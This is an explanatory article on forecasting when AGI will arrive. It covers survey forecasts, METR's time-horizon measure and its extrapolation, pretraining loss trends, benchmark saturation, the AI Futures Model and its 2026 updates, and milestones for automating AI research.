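The Forecasting Research Institute also asked the public the AGI question, but its summary gives dates only for experts and superforecasters. The summary does give the public's answers about *time horizons*. This measure, from the evaluation organisation METR, is how long a software task AI can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. The institute asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time at tasks of eight hours or more, and how long a task it would manage at that success rate by the end of 2026. The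 last column below shows how quickly the time horizon would have to double to go from the median answer for the end of 2026 to eight hours by the end of the median year given for that milestone.

| Group | Time horizon at end of 2026 | Year of eight-hour tasks | Implied doubling time after 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 | 1.7 years |
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 | 3.2 years |
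| Public | 3 hours | 2037 | 7.8 years |

The three groups gave nearly the same forecast for 2026, but their dates for eight-hour tasks differed by up to nine years. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, so the public expected one doubling in about eight months and then less than one and a half doublings in the next eleven years. Such a sudden slowdown is hard to explain. Medians from two questions need not describe any one person's view, but these answers suggest that many people did not check their long-range forecast against their short-range one. The experts' answers also imply a marked but smaller slowdown.

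Careless answers from a minority probably don't explain why the public expects slower progress. Murphy and colleagues had accuracy scores from earlier studies for some of the public sample, and those who had scored well did not consistently expect faster or slower progress than those who had scored poorly.

Opinion polls add little because many don't ask for a date. Murphy and colleagues point out that the Pew Research Center asked Americans for their opinions on AI's impact over the next twenty years, but not to forecast anything measurable. LEAP's eighth wave included a similar question, and 42% of the public expected AI's overall effect on the United States to be positive, compared with 57.5% of experts. These answers don't show when people expect AGI, since someone who expects AI to be harmful may think AGI will arrive next year or in fifty years.

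Questions that name both a capability and a year are more useful. Sacher and colleagues, for example, asked whether AI would be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, and 39% of American adults thought it would. That figure is a share of people, so reading it as a probability would repeat the error in LEAP's first report. If people say yes whenever they think something is more than 50% likely, the average probability across all respondents could be anywhere from about 20% to about 70%. Nobel-level discovery is also a different target from AGI, since a system might make discoveries in chemistry and still be unable to do an office manager's job.

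Even a well-worded poll would be weak evidence of when AGI will arrive. Averaging many guesses works well when people's errors are independent and cancel out, as when a crowd estimates the weight of an ox. Most people learn about AI from the same news and few products, so their errors are likely to be in the same direction. Consistent with this, Todd, a member of the LEAP panel, found that the public and superforecasters underestimated recent AI progress more than experts did.

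The public has one advantage over the experts in that most people did not choose a career because they believed in AI. The institute weighted LEAP's public sample to match the American population by age, income, education and party, but the sample is still unusual because most of its members had already chosen to spend weeks on forecasting studies.

Public expectations are better evidence of how people will behave. Someone who thinks AI won't do a day's programming until 2037 has little reason to avoid a programming degree in 2026, and may see no urgent need for a law on automation. The public's forecasts are therefore useful to a government that wants to know whether people are preparing for AGI, even if those forecasts are wrong.

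## Measured trends used as milestones

Instead of collecting opinions about AI progress through surveys and panels, forecasters can measure how fast AI is improving and extrapolate the trend. People who expect AGI within a few years most often cite METR's time horizons, which measure AI by the length of the tasks it can complete. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* says that engineers, researchers and businesspeople keep posting screenshots of the graph to suggest that AI may soon replace many knowledge workers. The AI Futures Project has called the time-horizon measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

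### How METR measures a time horizon

The method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) starts with 170 tasks of very different lengths, nearly all in software. Picking out the one file that contains a shell script takes a person three seconds, writing a program to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies takes eight hours. A computer can score every task.

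Skilled people then attempt the tasks while being timed. METR's testers had about five years' experience on average, and their attempts took 2,529 hours in total. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so a task that took one person two hours and another eight counts as a four-hour task. Researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no human times.

Next, each AI model attempts each task about eight times, and every attempt counts as a success or a failure. METR then fits an S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, to the model's success rate against the logarithm of task length:

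> p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (ln h − ln t)))

- p is the probability that the model succeeds.
- t is the task's length in human time.
- h is the model's 50% time horizon.
- β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half. The 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/β). Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, and a ratio of five corresponds to a β of about 0.86. All these lengths are how long tasks take humans, so a model with a 27-hour horizon may work for much less than 27 hours.

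A horizon is also not a wall, because the model fails some shorter tasks and completes some longer ones. How many depends on the shape of the curve. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), by the philosopher Toby Ord, considers a simpler curve in which an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task. For a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours, the two curves give these success rates:

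| Task length for a person | Logistic curve, β = 0.86 | Constant chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 94% | 97% |
| 5.4 hours | 80% | 87% |
| 27 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 167 hours | 17% | 1% |

The model already completes a sixth of month-long tasks on the first curve, but almost none on the second. Many employers would want horizons measured at very high success rates such as 95%, but Kwa and colleagues had too little data to do this.

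### From one hour to 27

In March 2025, METR estimated the best model's 50% horizon at about an hour and found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. The current version of METR's paper gives a horizon of 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, compared with two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019. It puts the doubling time at 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days, and notes that o3 was already above the trend.

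Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the best public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours by November 2026, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Models took 20 months to go from one hour to 27, which is almost five doublings, or about one every 4.2 months. At the older pace, they would have reached only about seven hours. The comparison is rough because METR changed the tasks in between.

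METR had to change its tasks because models had outgrown the old ones, most of which took people eight hours or less, as it noted in February 2026. A model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, is hard to estimate when the model fails few of the available tasks. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than three and a half doublings above the bottom, or 13 months of progress at the recent pace. The same month, METR wrote that its results were becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis. Correcting one modelling mistake had reduced the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

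The growth rate is more trustworthy than any single horizon, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks shifts all the models' horizons together. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data in several ways, and the doubling time never changed by as much as 10%. The horizons were less stable, since a systematic error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. One untested possibility is that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they should and could make the doubling time wrong too.

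Successive doublings of the time horizon may not be equally difficult either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used results from 26 AIs on 228 tasks to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI depends on how long it takes humans. Difficulty hardly rose between two and 30 minutes, so going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Part of the earlier growth in time horizons may therefore reflect this easy stretch. Today's leading models are far past it, so it cannot explain their recent pace, but nobody knows whether there is another easy or hard stretch between 27 hours and a month.

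### Extrapolating to a working month

Kwa and colleagues chose 167 hours, a working month, as their target. New employees often begin to be useful after about that long, so a system with a one-month horizon might be able to learn what it needs to know about a company as an employee does. Getting there from 27 hours takes

> log₂(167 ÷ 27) ≈ 2.6 doublings.

If each doubling takes 3.6 months, the total is 9.5 months, which leads to September 2027. If each takes seven months, the total is 18 months, which leads to June 2028. Both dates are earlier than Kwa and colleagues' central estimate of mid-2029, though they also found that the faster trend of 2024 and 2025 would bring the date forward to about 2027.

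Other thresholds and other kinds of work give quite different dates:

| Target | Assumed horizon now | Doublings | At 3.6 months | At 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month, 50% success | 27 hours | 2.6 | September 2027 | June 2028 |
| One month, 80% success | 5.4 hours | 5.0 | May 2028 | October 2029 |
| One month, 50% success, on harder-to-check work | 2.7 hours | 6.0 | September 2028 | May 2030 |
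| One year (2,000 hours), 50% success | 27 hours | 6.2 | October 2028 | July 2030 |

The 5.4 hours assumes that the 80% horizon is still five times shorter than the 50% horizon. The 2.7 hours is a hypothetical figure for a model whose horizon on some kind of work is a tenth as long as on METR's tasks. At the recent pace, that difference delays reaching the target by only a year. A tenfold error in the starting point shifts the date by 3.3 doublings, however distant the target, but an error in the doubling time adds up with every doubling. For the one-year target, the choice between the two paces matters more than any plausible error in the 27 hours.

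Kwa and colleagues warn that most of their uncertainty comes from sources that no confidence interval includes. Growth could slow when companies can no longer increase computing power so quickly, or speed up when AI does more of the research. They also note that an AGI could have an infinite time horizon, since it might do anything a person could do in any amount of time. A trend with a fixed doubling time never reaches infinity, so some forecasting models make each doubling faster than the last.

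### From month-long software tasks to AGI

If a model does complete half of METR's month-long tasks in September 2027, whether it is close to AGI will depend first on how well success at checkable tasks carries over to work that nobody can score automatically.

Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the AI works or resources are limited. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on both, with no sign of a plateau on the messier ones. This supports people who expect AGI soon, since a constant gap means that models reach the same level on messy tasks, only later. However, even the messiest tasks were much tidier than most jobs.

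METR's November update also included tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, METR found that models had improved on tasks that are hard to score, so the weakness may not last.

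The research organisation Epoch AI looked for a recent acceleration in AI progress and found it in three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics. A computer can check answers in these fields, so companies can improve models quickly through *reinforcement learning*, which rewards a model for correct answers. Epoch AI warns that progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much. It also tried six leading models on work that its own staff do. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch AI sets for an employee, including the two that rank highest on its index of AI capabilities. One organisation's tasks are a small sample, but they are closer to a job than METR's are, and they suggest that even the best models of late 2026 lag on work that a computer can't easily check.

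Horizons also depend on whose work is timed. Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some of METR's own programming tasks, and the contractors took five to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. AI did about as well as the contractors' times would predict. By that ratio, work that takes a newcomer 27 hours could take an experienced employee 1.5 to 5.4 hours, and a newcomer's month of work could take one to four days. An AI that can do a contractor's month of work would be very valuable, but it would not necessarily match a specialist who has spent years on the same system.

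The time a task takes people is an imperfect measure of how difficult it is for AI. Ord notes that AI struggles with some spatial problems that people solve quickly, and quickly does other things that would take people an extremely long time. Kwa and colleagues also found that time horizons can differ by a large factor between fields. A software trend therefore can't establish when AI will match people in every field, and it provides no date at all for physical work.

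Measured human completion times will be scarce for very long tasks. Having two specialists attempt each of 50 month-long tasks would take 16,700 hours, or about eight years of one person's work. Many of the attempts would fail, as about half did on METR's original longer tasks. Cotra writes that the longest tasks already rely more often on guessed times. If METR has to guess that a task takes a month, an error in that guess directly affects the horizon it calculates.

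Reliability matters more when no one can tell whether the AI has failed. If attempts are independent, a system with a 50% success rate has a 94% chance of succeeding at least once in four attempts at the same project. That is good enough if the attempts use few resources and a test identifies the correct result. But if a company needs four different projects to succeed and cannot check them, the chance that all four succeed is 6%. In practice, repeated attempts often fail for the same reason, so retrying helps less than the 94% figure suggests.

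A month-long horizon is therefore better as a reason to reconsider a forecast than as a date for AGI. Sarma and colleagues argue that once AI can complete software projects of several weeks by itself, anyone who still expects AGI to be far off should revise the assumptions behind that view.

### Pretraining loss

A language model first learns to predict text, in a stage called *pretraining*. The text is split into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the model gives a probability to each possible next token. Its *loss* is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Its *perplexity* is e raised to the power of the loss. Lower values of both mean better predictions. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of about 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing at random between two equally likely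 tokens.

In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on the same private sample of the company's code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. Perplexity went from falling about 2% a year to falling about 14% a year. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the resources used in training, would instead suggest a slowdown.

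One possible cause is that AI has begun to speed up AI research. A less dramatic one, which gw (2026) argues for in *gw's Shortform*, is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up. Brockman described the model released around the time of the break as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If gw is right, the fall should slow once OpenAI has used up its backlog of ideas and spare computing power. The new line is based on less than a year of models from one company, so it would be unwise to extend it far into the future.

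Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two general measures of capability, the Epoch Capabilities Index and the MCI, show no such change of pace. METR tentatively explains this by differences in how well models use long outputs. Loss measures each prediction separately, whereas a model taking a test can write out pages of reasoning before it answers.

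OpenAI wants to use loss for more than forecasting. On 30 November, according to The Next Web, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. Pachocki had suggested perplexity as a measure. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a member of METR who considers perplexity a much better basis for a limit than computing power, because companies keep finding ways to get more from the same computers.

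Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve and offering to collaborate. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but objects to basing a limit on it, because loss does not capture the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining and so misses much of what makes models capable. He adds that loss is easy to game and that limiting it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

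Models can improve without their loss falling, and there is some evidence of how much. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared models that anyone can download. Among those with the same perplexity, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose about half as fast as the best scores among all downloadable models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If that also holds for the leading companies, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it does, and companies would presumably put more effort into other methods under a cap.

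The same finding counts against using a given loss as a milestone for AGI, because a model with that loss would be more capable in 2028 than in 2026. It is also unknown what loss an AGI would need. Time horizons at least use a unit that can be compared with a job.

### Why benchmark milestones expire

Many forecasts use a benchmark score as a milestone, such as 90% on an exam. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. ARC-AGI-3 took about eight months. Once a benchmark is saturated, its scores still show when models passed the milestone, but a forecaster can no longer use them to tell whether progress is speeding up or slowing down.

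*Contamination*, which means that test questions or their answers were in the training data, can make a model pass too early. Imagine a model that can solve 80% of questions it has never seen, and suppose it has memorised the answers to half of an exam. It scores

> 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 80% = 90%,

and passes a 90% milestone without the ability the milestone was meant to indicate. Sarma and colleagues report documented contamination across widely used tests. They recommend secret questions, monthly replacements and tests that a program generates on the spot. Each of these makes it harder to compare this year's score with last year's.

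Time horizons have an advantage here, because METR can replace the tasks and keep the same unit. In January 2026, METR used a larger set of tasks to re-estimate the horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured. Some of the others were no longer available to test. The new estimates generally fell within the old confidence intervals. But METR can keep using the unit only as long as someone can find out how long the new tasks take people.

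A forecaster who predicts "a 50% time horizon of 167 hours by the end of 2027" has to state which version of METR's tasks counts and how to resolve the forecast if none of them is long enough. Otherwise a model might be able to do a month's work in 2027 while the forecast remains unresolved because there is no month-long test.

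## Models that connect measurements to AGI through intermediate milestones

Extrapolating a trend in time horizons predicts only when AI systems will reach longer time horizons. To predict a date for AGI, a forecaster also needs a model, meaning a set of assumptions about which ability comes next, how much improvement it requires, and how much each ability speeds up work on the next. The model's intermediate milestones have earlier dates than AGI, so observers may find its mistakes before the AGI date.

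### Forecasts from computing power

The best-known early model relied mainly on computing power. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI by comparing training with the processes that produced human intelligence. Cotra called these comparisons *biological anchors*. One of them was the computation a brain does while a person grows up. At about 10^15 operations a second for a billion seconds, or roughly 30 years, that comes to

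> 10^15 × 10^9 = 10^24 operations.

The largest anchor was all the computation done by animals' nervous systems over evolution, about 10^41 operations. Cotra gave each of six anchors a weight, then estimated when a developer could afford the computation required, given cheaper hardware, better algorithms and larger budgets. The median date was about 2050. In 2022 Cotra moved it to about 2040.

The largest anchor is 10^17 times the smallest. If the computation a developer could afford, adjusted for better algorithms, grew tenfold every two years, it would take 34 years to grow from the smallest anchor to the largest. The forecast date therefore depends heavily on how much weight each anchor is given, which is a matter of judgement. Developers passed the smallest anchor, 10^24 operations, in about 2022 without producing transformative AI, although Cotra had given that anchor little weight.

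Tom Davidson, a colleague of Cotra's, added a feedback loop in 2023. In this model, AI that can do part of the world's cognitive work helps design chips and algorithms, which brings the next improvement sooner. Davidson's central estimate was that AI would go from being able to do a fifth of cognitive tasks to all of them in about three years. This period of accelerating progress is called *takeoff*, and later models forecast it separately from its start date.

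### AI 2027 and titotal's critique

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described such a takeoff month by month. In the scenario, AI automates coding early in 2027, then AI research, and becomes superintelligent (far better than the best people at every cognitive task) by the end of the year. A co-author's Astral Codex Ten post, *Introducing AI 2027*, suggests reading it as roughly an "80th percentile fast scenario", since most of the team's median forecasts were later.

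The group published a timeline model alongside the story. Its target was a "superhuman coder", and one of its two methods extended METR's time horizons until they were long enough. In June 2025 titotal, the blogger who later explained the error in the LEAP report, published a detailed critique of that model. The main complaint concerned a version of the curve in which each doubling of the time horizon took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T months, all the doublings together take

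> T + 0.9T + 0.81T + … = T ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10T.

With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, wherever it starts. An AI that starts with a horizon of one hour reaches a working year of 2,000 hours in 31 months. An AI that starts with a horizon of one second, 3,600 times shorter, takes only ten months longer. If every doubling took 4.5 months, the shorter starting horizon would add 53 months. The forecast therefore depended mostly on the assumption of acceleration and very little on the measured horizon.

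titotal also found that the accelerating curve fitted METR's past data badly. The other method estimated how long AI would take to get from a saturated research benchmark to real engineering, and titotal objected that it consisted largely of guesses about the gaps in between.

Eli Lifland, who had led the work on the model, accepted several of the criticisms and corrected it. Partly because of those corrections, Lifland's median for TED-AI moved from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025. But Lifland defended some acceleration, since steady doubling never reaches an infinite horizon. That is a good reason to expect the trend to accelerate eventually, but it doesn't establish when the acceleration begins or how sharp it is, and those two numbers determined the model's forecast date.

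### The AI Futures Model, step by step

On 31 December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced the old model with the AI Futures Model. Its first major milestone is the *Automated Coder*, reached when the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

The inputs are estimates of past and future computing power, for training models and for running experiments, and of the number of human researchers. The model combines hardware and algorithms in one quantity, *effective compute*:

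> E = C × S

C is the computation used in training, and S is software efficiency, which measures how much computation better algorithms save. Doubling S improves a model as much as doubling C does. Since August 2026 the authors have expressed the result on the scale of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which rises in a straight line with the logarithm of E:

> ECI = a + b × log(E)

The constants a and b fit the index's level and growth at the time, which were 161 points and 15 points a year.

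Next, the model estimates how time horizons rise with effective compute. A forecaster chooses the horizon that an Automated Coder would need, and the fitted relationship gives the effective compute at which AI reaches that horizon. The model then estimates when a company will have that much effective compute.

AI doesn't wait for that date to start helping. As effective compute grows, AI takes over a larger share of coding tasks, so researchers can run more experiments. Computing power limits how many, because a company can't test a thousand ideas on hardware that has room for ten. The number of experiments and the researchers' *taste*, their skill at choosing which ones to run, together determine how quickly S improves:

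> research effort = experiments completed × research taste

Each improvement also makes the next one harder to find, so the feedback loop accelerates only if research effort grows fast enough to compensate.

After the Automated Coder, taste becomes the main limit. The model estimates how quickly AI's taste rises through the range found among human researchers. The next milestone, the *Superhuman AI Researcher* (SAR), is reached when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Continued growth in effective compute then leads to TED-AI and superintelligence.

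| Quantity | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Past time horizons | METR's results | Measured |
| Current doubling time of horizons | 4 months (Kokotajlo), 4.5 months (Lifland), in April 2026 | Measured trend, but a judgement about which period to use |
| 80% horizon an Automated Coder needs | 1 year (Kokotajlo), in April 2026 | Judgement |
| How much faster each doubling gets | Varies by author | Judgement |
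| Growth in computing power and staff | Separate yearly estimates | Partly measured, then projected |
| Speed of improvement in AI's research taste | 3 (Kokotajlo), 2.3 (Lifland), on the model's own scale | Judgement, with some early test results |

The horizon requirement is a good example of how a judgement can move a date. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. One reason was that new models had kept up a fast trend. Another was that Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed Kokotajlo enough to cut the required 80% horizon from three years to one. At a constant four months per doubling, that cut alone saves

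> log₂(3) × 4 ≈ 6 months,

a substantial part of the total shift, and no measurement had produced it.

Even with the lower requirement, a simple extrapolation gives a date more than a year later than Kokotajlo's median. The record 80% horizon in April 2026 was about 1.5 hours. Reaching 2,000 hours would take 10.4 more doublings, or until autumn 2029 at four months each. Kokotajlo's date is earlier because the model assumes that the doublings get faster and that AI speeds up the research behind them.

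When later asked why Kokotajlo's and Lifland's dates differed, the AI Futures Project listed some parameters but attributed the biggest difference outside the model to "vibes". Kokotajlo's intuition was that progress in coding agents leads to an Automated Coder in 2027 or perhaps 2028, while Lifland's was that it will take longer. A reader who prefers one author's date is therefore largely choosing between two intuitions.

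### A delay "to 2034"

The authors' medians have moved in both directions since *AI 2027*:

| Published | Coding milestone | SAR | TED-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Lifland 2030 | – | Kokotajlo 2028, Lifland 2031 |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | Kokotajlo late 2029, Lifland early 2032 | – | Kokotajlo December 2030, Lifland January 2035 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo mid-2028, Lifland mid-2030 | – | About 1.5 years earlier for both |
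| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Kokotajlo end of 2028 | – |
| November 2026 | – | 2027, all authors | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

The coding milestone in the first row is the superhuman coder, which is similar to the Automated Coder but somewhat stronger.

In January 2026 some press reports said that the authors had moved their forecast from 2027 to 2034. These reports confused the mode with the median and also compared different milestones. The 2034 date was for superintelligence, several milestones after the Automated Coder, whereas 2027 was the scenario's year for everything from automated coding onwards. No author had announced the seven-year delay that the reports implied. A fair comparison is between one author's forecasts for the same milestone, as in the AI Futures Project's correction later that month.

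### Speed-ups and revenue

By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had become dissatisfied with time horizons. Their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* concedes that nobody knows which horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. It adds that people who disagree about how much the trend accelerates can forecast vastly different dates, a point titotal had made a year earlier.

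Their preferred replacement is *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the simple version of the method assumes that the extra part, uplift minus 1, doubles at a steady rate. If u₀ is today's uplift, u₁ is the uplift that corresponds to an Automated Coder and d is the doubling time, the wait is

> d × log₂((u₁ − 1) ÷ (u₀ − 1)).

Kokotajlo's medians were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. That gives 5 × log₂(19), or 21 months. Changing one number at a time has these effects:

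| Assumption | Wait from August 2026 | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 21 months | May 2028 |
| Uplift today is 4 | 13 months | September 2027 |
| Uplift today is 1.04 | 44 months | April 2030 |
| Doubling takes 3.6 months | 15 months | November 2027 |
| Automated Coder needs an uplift of 32 | 25 months | September 2028 |

The endpoint matters much less than it does for time horizons, which is an improvement, but today's uplift is very uncertain. Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4 in April 2026. A METR study had found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought those figures were too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part and risk working without it. Kokotajlo's estimate of 2 is a compromise between conflicting sources.

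The third method uses the leading AI company's revenue, which has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI. A forecaster guesses how much a company with an Automated Coder would earn, then uses this trend to estimate the ECI score required. Revenue is easy to check, but it also depends on prices, competition and how much computing power the company reserves for customers.

All three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which made him slightly more confident. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because one person chose the inputs for all three methods, and the methods share the same account of how AI speeds up research. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that they may have been biased towards confirming their existing views, though they tried not to look at results while choosing the numbers.

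The August update also made clear that the forecasts now assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a missed date would not refute the forecasts if governments or companies had slowed AI down.

### The update of November 2026

Three months later the authors' dates moved much further, mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a METR team spent 11 weeks on the assessment, reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. The team found that the pace had roughly doubled and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. The speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models.

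Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, converted this into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI alone. Their own model had not seen it coming. In August even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, gave less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November. They then estimated the date of a Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways:

| Method | SAR |
|---|---|
| Straight-line extrapolation of AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
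| Staff's own reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Growth in research speed-up per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The last method runs the old model thousands of times with different inputs and discards the runs that disagree with the new evidence. This works well if the model's structure is right and only its inputs were wrong. But the remaining runs use inputs that were very unlikely under the old model, and a factor missing from the model could also explain the surprising evidence. Adding a second condition, a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026, made the forecast dates later. Lifland and colleagues looked for the reason their model had failed but could not reach a firm conclusion.

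The crux is how much faster researchers must be working for progress to double. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works it out in stages. Training compute has not sped up, so software must improve more than twice as fast to double the overall pace, perhaps 2.5 times as fast. Software progress in turn needs both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two are equally important,

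> software progress = √(labour × experiment compute).

With experiment compute on its usual trend, labour has to rise by a factor of 2.5², or about 6. Cotra raises this to perhaps 10, since faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff had informally reported a speed-up of 12, which seemed consistent with her estimate.

Tadepalli (2026) had at first largely agreed, but came to doubt two of these steps in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*. Tadepalli argues that a company should give its researchers more compute for experiments as they become more productive, and that METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in experiment compute. In Cotra's formula, doubling experiment compute would reduce the labour factor from about 6 to about 3.

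Tadepalli also checked the staff's reports by working out what they would imply. If AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. OpenAI's median researcher would give up only 40% of the team's headcount or 30% of its computing power rather than lose the best models, which by the same reasoning implies that AI makes researchers about 1.3 times as fast. That would raise the overall pace of progress by only 10–12%.

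OpenAI asked its researchers to compare the best models with GPT-5.2 rather than with no AI, so 1.3 understates the total benefit. The question also covered a different company, and Tadepalli expects the true figure to be higher. Still, the objection seriously weakens the figure of 12, which came from emoji reactions in a Slack poll. Tadepalli adds that Google DeepMind caught up in public benchmarks during 2026, although its reported research automation looked more like OpenAI's than Anthropic's. Its catching up would be surprising if automation already determined which company was ahead.

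METR's finding is a good reason to move dates earlier, as most forecasters who commented on it did. It is a much weaker reason to put SAR in a particular year, because the jump from August's median to November's depends on evidence that Anthropic largely redacted and on a model that had just failed a test.

### Can anyone check the Automated Coder?

The Automated Coder milestone is defined by a company's choice between giving up its engineers and giving up AI. Companies use both, and nobody will force them to choose. Whether the milestone has arrived depends on what a company would do if it had to choose, which its managers may not know.

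Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, proposes a clearer set of milestones, based on how much output falls when people or machines disappear:

- *Adequacy*: machines alone can make some progress, however slowly.
- *Parity*: losing the machines would reduce output more than losing the people.
- *Supremacy*: output would rise if the people left.

Cotra applies each of these to AI research and to AI production, which includes chips, factories and power plants. An earlier milestone of Cotra's, "full automation" of AI research, requires that firing all the technical staff slow progress by less than 25%. In this invented company, people and AI together produce 100 units of work:

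| Output without AI | Output without people | Milestone reached |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | None |
| 20 | 3 | Adequacy |
| 5 | 6 | Parity |
| 2 | 80 | Full automation |
| 1 | 103 | Supremacy |

If the work is coding, the third row also describes an Automated Coder. Forced to choose, the company would keep the AI, which produces six units alone, over the engineers, who produce five. Yet losing the engineers would still reduce its output by 94%. An Automated Coder may therefore arrive while human engineers are still indispensable.

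Cotra's scheme is easier to reason about because it replaces a preference with a quantity, but that quantity is also hard to observe. Cotra concedes that nobody will notice adequacy at first, since no company would hand its research to AI that could barely do it. In April 2026, Cotra thought AI might already have reached research adequacy without anyone noticing, and expected parity about two years after adequacy and supremacy within a year after that. Only supremacy would change how companies behave, because they would then save money by removing people.

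To get closer to an answer, a company could have some teams code without AI for a month while similar teams of agents work without engineers, then have independent reviewers compare the results. This would miss problems that take longer than a month to appear, such as code that nobody can maintain a year later, but it would be better evidence than asking staff what they would give up.

Sarma and colleagues suggest that forecasters should revise their views if AI completes software projects that take several weeks, or if it automates more than half of AI research. Neither event gives a date for AGI, but outsiders could at least see the first, because customers would be buying the completed software.

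"More than half" again depends on what is counted. Epoch AI has published a list of over sixty tasks in AI research and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. If 20 of 60 tasks were rated 5 and another 15 were rated 4, AI would have automated 58% of them counting both ratings, but 33% counting only the 5s. Weighting the tasks by researchers' time would give another figure. Anthropic's own estimate for August 2026, made by a different method, was 26%. Forecasters should therefore specify the task list, the lowest rating that counts as automated, and the weights before the figure gets close to half.

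Anthropic's safety policy depends on a milestone of its own, so the milestone commits the company to more than a forecast would. According to Cotra, the threshold requires overall progress to be twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI automation as a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors in November that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on its assessment, saw only the public version and concluded from it that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's mid-July models had crossed an early-warning threshold.

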